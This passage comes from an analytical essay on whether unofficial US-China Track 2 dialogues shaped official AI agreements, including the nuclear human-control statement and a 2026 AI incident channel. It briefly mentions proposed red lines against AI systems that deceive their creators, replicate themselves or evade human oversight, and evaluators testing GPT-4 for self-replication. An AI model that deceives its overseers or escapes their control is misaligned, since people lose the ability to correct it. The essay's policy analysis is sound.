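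This case differs from the black boxes because the ideas began with officials. Getting officials to listen is one of the usual obstacles for unofficial experts, but here US officials were using them to find out what Beijing might accept. The experts therefore had a smaller role, closer to that of a messenger.

Beran's account is better evidence than most because she received the unofficial input and negotiated the final arrangement. But she is not a neutral witness, because when she spoke to NPR in September 2026, she was about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several Track 2 dialogues. She also did not say which formats the Americans suggested, how Chinese participants reacted, or whether the final arrangement resembled any of those formats.

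The two governments might have restored the talks without the Track 2 dialogues, since both presidents wanted a successful summit and military communication was an obvious thing to announce. Even if the dialogues did not change the outcome, they may have saved the negotiators some time by ruling out formats that Beijing would have rejected.

### What evaluators have found

Researchers know little about how often transfer, the movement of ideas from unofficial dialogues into official talks, works. Jones (2021) wrote in *Best Practices in Track Two Diplomacy* that dialogues pose unusual research problems because they are often confidential. *Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (Paffenholz and Hashem, 2022), a study of Yemen and Syria, has a separate appendix on the difficulties of tracking transfer.

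Çuhadar and Dayton found that most existing studies were descriptive and covered only one initiative or one conflict. They listed *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), Dalia Dassa Kaye's book on dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia, among the few that had examined effects on official negotiations more systematically. Several studies of Israeli-Palestinian dialogues found that they had some effect on official negotiations, but mostly on the process rather than the outcome, so negotiators might understand each other better and still fail to agree.

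Their own research covered 79 Israeli-Palestinian projects between 1992 and 2004, a large sample for this field. In 38 of these, professionals or other members of the elite worked towards a specific result, such as a plan for sharing water. The researchers classified the projects by aim and participants but did not measure how many succeeded. For evidence about methods, they relied on 19 interviews and two workshops, with 39 practitioners in all.

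The practitioners disagreed about what works. One recommended inviting only senior people, another preferred technical experts with political connections, and a third favoured journalists. Nobody had tested these theories properly. Some practitioners also had a reason not to cooperate because they were competing for donors' money, so they had little chance to learn from one another.

Most studies of dialogues that aim at a specific result define success as influence on a negotiation or a policy. Fisher and colleagues reported in 2023 that evidence of such influence still came mainly from single cases. A few studies of participants' attitudes use controlled experiments, but warmer feelings may fade after people go home. Even if those feelings last, they do not necessarily change a country's policy.

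Çuhadar compared four Israeli-Palestinian dialogues and found that close ties to decision-makers were not enough to get ideas into the official negotiations. Ideas tended not to carry over if they reached only one side, or if leaders were unwilling to push for them. David Capie's work on Southeast Asia suggests that officials are most receptive in times of change, when they are looking for new ideas. The test-ban story fits both findings quite well. The black-box proposal reached both governments shortly before the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis made their leaders more willing to compromise, but neither would compromise enough on inspections.

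Ronald Fisher compared nine cases and found that unofficial dialogues often helped the wider peace effort. But he had helped develop the method, and he chose well-regarded dialogues, so he was likely to find that they did some good.

Self-assessment is a problem throughout the field. The practitioners Çuhadar and Dayton interviewed were describing their own projects, and *Tracking for peace*, by de Vries and Maoz, relied on the experiences of Israeli-Jewish participants. People who took part know things that outsiders can't, but they have also spent weeks on a dialogue and may need to raise money for the next one, so they may overstate its influence. Even so, de Vries and Maoz's participants described obstacles that limited their influence.

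A newsletter from Pugwash (1964) shows how easily participants can overstate their influence. It says there is "little doubt" that a discussion at the 1962 Cambridge conference inspired a Soviet proposal at the United Nations later that year, under which each side would keep a minimum nuclear deterrent during disarmament. As evidence, it cites the close match between ideas at Pugwash and in the official talks. But Soviet scientists at Pugwash knew something of their government's thinking, so they could have brought the idea to Cambridge rather than taken it home from there.

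A better way to judge such claims is process tracing, which means checking for the evidence that each step should have left if the claim were true. For the black boxes, historians have a dated suggestion by six scientists, a similar Soviet offer within about two months, letters between the two leaders and records of officials discussing sites. They also know that an American panel had thought of unmanned stations three years earlier, so Pugwash deserves less credit. They know this because the governments eventually opened their files, but most of the official papers on US-China relations since 2022 will probably remain closed for decades.

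## Have unofficial dialogues changed what governments discuss on AI?

Unofficial dialogues have probably helped get some AI topics onto the official agenda, but nobody has published good evidence that they made official discussion more technical.

Process tracing can separate these two kinds of influence. For either claim to hold, the unofficial experts must have had the idea before officials acted on it, and must have told somebody who could use it. Officials must then have done something they would not have done otherwise. Dates are the easiest evidence to find, but they mostly help to rule claims out, because an idea that came before a decision may still have had no effect on it, especially if many other people had the same idea. A memo in which a negotiator credits an unofficial paper with changing the government's proposal would be much stronger evidence.

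It also matters whether governments have changed the topic, their positions or the depth of their discussion. Agreeing to discuss AI accidents changes the topic, while dropping opposition to a hotline changes a government's position. The discussion gets deeper only if governments work out details, such as how much damage an accident must do before one side has to call the other.

### The November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

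When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Sensi's *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide*. They also agreed that the risks of military AI needed careful thought.

The statement is not binding, and it covers less than it may seem to. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, explained that American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces to carry them out. The leaders' statement covers only decision-making. Suppose an AI system wrongly reports that missiles are on their way, and a president with ten minutes to respond orders a launch. The launch would be consistent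 with the statement because a human controlled the decision.

Shanahan also worried about systems with no formal connection to nuclear weapons. An analyst might use a chatbot to help write an ordinary intelligence assessment, which then feeds into a second assessment that reaches the president. By that point, nobody may know that AI was involved. He wanted American leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear planning.

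The statement meets none of the five markers. It does not define human control, contains no figures or tests, and gives neither side a way to check on the other or an office to contact.

### Where the nuclear wording came from

Shanahan told NPR that "years of quiet dialogue" had made this agreement possible. The unofficial teams from Brookings and Tsinghua had reached a similar agreement first. By early 2024, Brookings was reporting that both teams wanted humans, not AI, to keep control of the final decision on nuclear use and to be accountable for it. But American officials had held much the same view for longer.

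The notes to Shanahan's own article trace the idea through government documents, including a UN working paper that Britain, France and the United States submitted in 2022. They also cite the original draft of a US State Department declaration on military AI, which contained a passage on nuclear weapons that the department cut from the final version. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, suggested requiring "a human in the loop" as one way to manage nuclear risk, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*.

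| Date | Who | What humans should control |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Britain, France and the United States | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| 2023 | State Department, in a draft only | The same |
| June 2023 | Sullivan | The "command, control and deployment" of nuclear weapons |
| Early 2024 | Brookings and Tsinghua teams | The final decision to use nuclear weapons |
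| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

Colin Kahl was the Pentagon's top policy official in 2022 and later led the American team in the unofficial dialogue, so the idea may have come into the dialogue from the US government rather than the reverse. Either way, the US government did not need persuading, so if the dialogue changed any government's position, it was probably China's.

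The scope of the final statement offers some support for this. Like the unofficial agreement, it covers only the decision and not the information behind it, which the 2022 paper had included. The unofficial talks may have shown American negotiators how much Beijing could accept. But the negotiators could have learned this on their own, since the Chinese experts presumably had a good idea of what their government would refuse.

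The main rival explanation is official bargaining. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) recalled that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials were sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so an agreement with Washington would reveal a difference between Beijing and Moscow. If he is right, the bargaining had begun by November 2023. That month, Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reported that China was already showing signs that it was willing to keep AI out of nuclear command. In June 2024, Deputy Secretary of State Kurt Campbell told a conference that Beijing might be willing to discuss AI despite its reluctance to discuss the size of its nuclear arsenal, according to The Washington Times (2024).

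This does not prove Shanahan wrong. The unofficial teams had been meeting since 2019, and Brookings said they had worked discreetly, partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly. They may have agreed on the principle well before anyone published it, and Chinese participants may have told Beijing that the Americans were serious, in which case the evidence is in Chinese files.

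Sullivan probably knows more about the American side of the negotiation than any unofficial participant. He attributed the statement to the negotiators and separately described Track 2 as valuable but no substitute for direct talks between governments. He has an interest in crediting diplomats, and Shanahan has an interest in crediting unofficial dialogues because he takes part in them.

The dates contradict one claim about the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue's influence. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation pays for the dialogue, told a Brookings webinar in January 2025 that the progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". The glossary came out in August 2024, at least nine months after the official bargaining started, and its first six terms concerned autonomy and weapons systems in general, not nuclear command. At the same event, Kahl more carefully noted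 that the dialogue had found agreement on the principle and that the presidents later endorsed it, which is true whether or not the dialogue influenced them.

### Did Track 2 put AI on the agenda in 2023?

An anonymous participant in a different series of dialogues told DefenseScoop that without Track 2, AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the seven results of the November 2023 summit between Biden and Xi. The participant said the subject was so complicated that officials on both sides first had to feel comfortable recommending it to their leaders.

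This claim sounds plausible, since organisations often avoid subjects that nobody in them understands. It also includes a mechanism, which most claims of influence lack. But officials had many other reasons to think about AI in 2023. ChatGPT had become famous, and Britain had just invited both governments to Bletchley. Breaking Defense noted that the Biden administration had made AI a signature issue, with a sweeping executive order, and was pushing hard for global norms on its military use. AI might well have reached the summit's agenda without any unofficial help, though officials might have been more nervous about discussing it.

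Even if the participant is right, Track 2 changed the topic of official talks without making them much deeper. Ryan Hass, who took part in the Brookings dialogue, called the first official session, in Geneva in May 2024, "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" on Brookings' podcast. The two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the outcome. By then the unofficial teams had been talking for more than four years and had begun comparing definitions, but their work had evidently not prepared the officials to agree on an agenda, let alone a definition.

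The nuclear statement did not use the unofficial teams' technical work either. They had compared what each country means by human control and found differences that would permit different weapons. Leaving this out may have been wise, since the leaders' sentence had already taken a year to negotiate and an argument about definitions might have prevented agreement. Sun Chenghao, a member of the Tsinghua team, seems to think the detail is still missing. In May 2026 he proposed deepening the consensus with more detailed, operational frameworks for assessing and controlling risk, and extending it to Britain, France and Russia, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

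### Who first proposed the incident channel?

In 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. So many people had called for a new dialogue that nobody can trace the agreement to one source. In January 2026, for example, Sullivan called for one, and at Davos Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the governments to revive their talks.

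The incident channel is easier to trace because it is more specific. An expert paper written after the November 2023 summit recommended that the two countries share information about AI incidents and near misses, according to Longterm Wiki's summary. Several Chinese and American experts later made related proposals.

| Date | Who | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| After the November 2023 summit | Expert paper | Sharing information about AI incidents and near misses |
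| May 2024 | Track 2 group that met in Thailand | Standards for investigating accidents with AI weapons |
| 12 May 2026 | Xiao Qian, Tsinghua University | Communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents |
| 14 May 2026 | Cai Cuihong, Fudan University | Incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning |
| After the May 2026 summit | Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh | A communication channel for voluntary notifications |
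| 20 September 2026 | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | A "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security |
| 25–26 September 2026 | Both governments | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |

The timing is consistent with a claim of influence. Xiao, who has helped run the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue since it began, published her proposal the day before President Trump's visit to Beijing started. Her technical reason for it was that one country could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack.

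Some of the wording also matches. The Chinese text of the September agreement appears in Huxiu's commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?", 2026). Its phrase for the channel translates as "communication channel for AI incidents", which is almost exactly the title of Elmgren and Koh's paper. But there are few ways to describe such a channel, and diplomats have used similar phrases for decades.

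A more unusual shared detail would be better evidence of borrowing. Elmgren and Koh defined an incident as a discrete event that requires an urgent large-scale response, and wanted to exclude clearly hostile acts by states. The public accounts of the September agreement contain neither idea. Except for the Thai meeting's proposal, the others in the table also came from individual experts, so even a proven link to one of those would not show that the idea came from an unofficial dialogue.

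At most, these dates show that people who talk to officials were already discussing the idea. Bessent did not have to invent it, but he could also have heard of it outside a Track 2 dialogue, because governments have been setting up crisis hotlines since the Cuban missile crisis.

### The Chinese ship

Another possible cause became public two days before Bessent announced his proposal. On 18 September, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) reported that a false intelligence report, produced with the help of AI, had circulated across the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits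 Times, 2026) adds that CNN relied on four anonymous sources and that an analyst had misidentified the cargo.

In Huxiu's more dramatic version, the analyst used a chatbot, and aircraft were already in the air when a senior colleague rejected the report. The article is by a blogger retelling CNN's story, so these details deserve some caution. He treats the incident as the direct cause of the new channel, mainly because CNN published its story on 18 September, talks took place on the 20th and an agreement came on the 26th. He acknowledges that neither government has linked the incident to the channel. When journalists asked China's foreign ministry about the ship, its spokesperson claimed to know nothing about it.

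CNN's story is unlikely to have produced a diplomatic proposal within two days. But some American officials had presumably known about the ship since the spring, so the incident could have worried them long before the public heard of it. The gap between CNN's story and the talks is therefore weak evidence either way. It would be more useful to know when Bessent's staff heard about the ship and whether they had started on the proposal by then.

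The channel also doesn't fit the incident very well. According to one account of his November speech, Bessent described each country alerting the other to incidents involving its own models. But the Americans did not know they had an AI incident until somebody checked the report. Before that, they believed they had caught a ship smuggling nuclear components, and would hardly have warned its owners. An ordinary military line would have been more useful, because an American officer could have used it to ask what the ship was carrying, although the answer might not have convinced anyone.

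If officials had designed a channel around the ship, they would probably have given it to the two militaries. The terms Bessent described better fit the danger of an AI model that can hack or a loss of control. The ship may still have made everyone more willing to reach an agreement.

It is a good illustration, though, of Shanahan's September 2025 warning that today's language models were too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that informs nuclear decisions, and that they could influence those decisions indirectly. The Lima statement would not have covered the mistake, because nobody was deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon.

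### Company warnings and the trade calendar

AI companies also sounded unusually worried that September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman scaled back his company's AI development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). OpenAI called for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up "secure channels of communication" about threats and vulnerabilities. Altman and other executives briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, and he was a guest at the White House dinner for Xi the next day.

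OpenAI's phrase is about as close to the official wording as anything the unofficial experts wrote. But OpenAI issued its statement in the week of the summit, so probably just after Bessent made his proposal. The statement may have made the agreement easier to announce, but it is unlikely to have been the source.

Earlier worries about powerful models are a better candidate. In May, Bessent was already describing the talks as a way to keep such models from non-state actors. According to AI Safety in China, an essay published that month by the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with close ties to China's security ministry, cited Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign of how fast the danger was growing. Both governments could see that danger without attending a dialogue, but Track 2 may have helped each see that the other was worried too.

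Trade talks probably explain the timing. When Trump and Xi announced the AI dialogue in May, they knew they would meet again in September. Hass said on Brookings' podcast that they would not have raised expectations this way unless they intended to show some progress by then. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart were already preparing the summit's economic results, and AI became the seventh of eight points, alongside tariff cuts that Huxiu put at $30 billion on each side. An incident channel suits such a list because it requires nothing of either side until its terms are set.

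A tariff deal cannot explain why the governments chose an incident channel rather than, for example, a joint research fund. The unofficial proposals may have given officials in a hurry an idea that experts in both countries already considered reasonable. If so, the proposals influenced the topic of the talks but not their technical depth. Huxiu reports that after the talks, Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the hotline as still only a concept.

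Bessent's November remarks about sharing test methods are a slightly stronger hint that technical ideas are passing from unofficial dialogues to officials. His hosts, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, had run the unofficial dialogue that urged talks on testing. He may have taken the idea from that dialogue, or he may have chosen a subject that his hosts would like. He could also have got the idea from other experts, or from the testing that American and British officials were already doing together.

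### Scientists' statements and multilateral talks

The ITU claimed that consensus statements from unofficial talks have informed official negotiations. It gave two examples, the statements from the scientists' meetings at Ditchley Park and in Beijing.

The Ditchley meeting ended on 20 October 2023, 12 days before the Bletchley summit began. The scientists at Ditchley and the governments at Bletchley both warned of grave dangers from advanced AI and called for countries to work together. But the scientists probably met too late to change much of the governments' declaration, since Britain had announced the summit in June and diplomats usually start drafting such texts more than two weeks ahead.

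Unofficial dialogues may have had more influence through the people who took part. According to the ITU, Karine Perset, who works on AI policy at the OECD, and Sana Khareghani, a former head of the British government's Office for AI, helped write the Ditchley statement. Either could have passed on an idea in a phone call, which would leave no citation. They could also have brought their institutions' ideas to Ditchley.

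The Beijing statement of March 2024 more closely matches later official language. It proposed red lines against AI systems that replicate themselves autonomously or deceive their creators. Ten weeks later, ministers in Seoul recognised that severe risks could come from models able to evade human oversight, including through deception or autonomous replication. Both texts name the same fairly specific pair of dangers, and officials do not often write about AI systems replicating themselves.

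The two texts may have a common source. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, evaluators had checked whether it could replicate itself, and by 2024 both dangers were familiar to anyone who worked on AI safety. Many of the officials preparing for Seoul were hearing from such people directly. The scientists' meetings are unusual because they bring Chinese and Western researchers together, but China did not sign the Seoul statement that contains the matching words.

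Ya-Qin Zhang's assertion that many governments drew on these statements needs stronger support. A government document that cites one of them, or an official's recollection of changing a draft after reading one, would be good evidence. A general resemblance between the statements and government documents is not enough, because hundreds of organisations were calling for safety tests and international cooperation at the time.

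The CICIR essay did cite a different kind of expert work, the *International AI Safety Report*, to argue that AI is advancing quickly and that managing its risks has become a global issue. Independent experts wrote that report, but governments commissioned it. This suggests that Chinese policy analysts will use international technical work when it has official backing, though a citation in an essay is much weaker evidence of influence than a change in policy.

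Yoshua Bengio helped start the scientists' dialogues, leads the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. If transfer between unofficial and official forums includes people as well as ideas, he is the clearest example. But governments had ample reason to choose him anyway, because he is one of the world's most cited computer scientists. His official reports are also much more technical than the statements he signed at the unofficial meetings, so the technical detail cannot have come from those statements.

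The Biden–Xi agreement is a better example, and it appears on the same page of the ITU's report, but the ITU lists it under "Bilateral Agreements" without connecting it to Track 2. The ITU also summarises the agreement as a promise that only humans will have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, which is firmer than the leaders' wording.

### How do participants get their ideas to officials?

American participants in the series that met in Thailand had unusually good access to their own government. According to DefenseScoop, they met Pentagon officials from policy and emerging technology offices before the trip and were due to meet them again afterwards. Former officials in the group also talked to their old colleagues, and one said they could "basically debrief over a beer". The same participant assumed that somebody at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans, but didn't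 mind because a Chinese intelligence report would get their message to Beijing faster.

These briefings show that ideas could have reached the right offices, which is more evidence than most claims of influence have. It remains unclear what the Pentagon did with those ideas, if anything.

This was in 2024, under Biden. Relying on old colleagues works best when they are still in office, and many of the best-known American participants served Democratic presidents. Kahl worked for Biden, and Hass helped to run Xi's state visit under Obama. Such people probably know fewer of Trump's appointees. Shanahan is an exception, since he ran the Pentagon's AI centre during Trump's first term.

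Participants have publicly been modest about their access to the current administration. R. David Edelman, who also worked in the Obama White House, told Brookings' podcast in July 2026 that a Track 2 dialogue can never claim more access than official talks, and that he hoped it would contribute better ideas. Hass said he had met scepticism about such dialogues both in government and since leaving. Bessent's appearance at the National Committee shows that a Track 2 organiser can still attract a cabinet member, though the event was a speech, not a session on how to test models.

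Access on the Chinese side is harder to judge. Huxiu reports that scholars talked while officials listened at the early Brookings–Tsinghua meetings. If so, ideas could have reached the Chinese government the same day, and the meetings were closer to Track 1.5 than the organisers' descriptions suggest. Xiao described a less direct route in the Brookings webinar. Tsinghua had built up a group of more than 20 Chinese experts who met among themselves from time to time, though not all could attend every round. A definition discussed in Munich could therefore reach Chinese specialists who had not been there, some of whom may advise the government.

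### What Chinese experts think of the results

Xiao believed that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had met its original aims of opening a channel of communication and building mutual understanding. But she added that tensions between the two countries had made progress difficult and somewhat limited. New American sanctions made meetings harder to hold. She thought scholars should do preparatory work on subjects that governments were not yet ready to discuss, so that it would be useful later. This claim is more cautious than Shanahan's.

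Her colleague Dong Ting thought it was more important for the glossary to explain why the two sides define terms differently than for them to agree on the definitions. By that standard, the dialogue can succeed even if no official ever uses its work, although seven years of meetings would be hard to justify if they didn't help anyone in government understand the other side better.

Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity specialist, made a stronger argument for technical detail. He recalled that governments spent a long time discussing how responsible states should behave in cyberspace but had no technical means of checking, so they ended up accusing one another of breaking the rules. He was glad that AI discussions had started with safety, which is more technical and offers more common ground, because nobody wants AI to get out of control. Lu was probably right about the common ground, but the official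 agreements so far look rather like the cyber norms he criticised, because they state a principle without any way to verify it.

*Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, had a segment on whether Track 2 is "merely talking." Xiao hosted Lu, a Fudan scholar and a researcher from Alibaba. The guests also discussed how companies could bring first-hand experience to the dialogues, which would add depth because most participants so far have come from security policy.

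Cai, the Fudan expert who proposed incident reporting, explained why Beijing might refuse even good technical ideas. AI Safety in China reports that she insisted on reciprocity, with China willing to exchange methods for evaluating models but not to accept risk assessments or compliance rules that the United States alone had defined. Beijing could easily raise the same objection if an American think tank gave both governments a finished test. A jointly drafted test would have a better chance, which is a good argument for drafting tests in unofficial dialogues.

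The sceptics still see some value in the dialogues. Scott Kennedy told NPR that they cannot make up for a lack of leadership but thought they could buy time, and Sullivan wanted unofficial talks to continue alongside official ones. The events of 2024 to 2026 mostly support the sceptics. Official talks on AI stopped for two years after Geneva, although the unofficial dialogues carried on, and resumed when two presidents wanted them to. This suggests that unofficial experts could not fill the gap in leadership.

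### What evidence would show deeper official discussion?

The most convincing public evidence of influence would be an unusual detail that appears first in an unofficial document and then in an official one. If the governments defined a catastrophic risk as one that would permanently harm 20% of a country's population, they would almost certainly have taken the definition from the American experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, because hardly anyone else uses that figure. A common phrase such as "human control" would not show influence, because the governments could easily have arrived at it independently.

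Official drafts would be even better evidence. Suppose an American draft of the incident channel's rules covered only accidents, an unofficial group then briefed the drafters on near misses, and the next draft included them. A historian with both drafts and the date of the briefing could make a strong case that the group had influenced the rules. The case would be stronger still if the official who made the change remembered making it because of the briefing.

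Attendance lists and agendas would also help show whether unofficial dialogues changed official talks. If officials asked for an unofficial paper on testing models for hacking ability and then spent a day comparing how each country does it, the discussion probably got deeper, even if the published summary was only two sentences long.

Very little of this is public. The Chinese announcement of September 2026 covers AI in three sentences. Brookings described discretion as a way to build the governments' confidence, but it also makes the dialogues' influence hard to check. Sarah Beran's account of how military talks resumed is still the most direct testimony from an American negotiator that an unofficial dialogue helped, and it was about arranging meetings, not AI.

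The lack of evidence is therefore a weak reason to conclude that the dialogues had no influence, though it is a better reason to doubt anyone who is certain they did. The incident channel may soon allow a fairer test, because its rules will have to define several terms that unofficial experts have already defined in print, including "incident" and "loss of control". If the governments publish those rules, anyone can compare the two sets of definitions.
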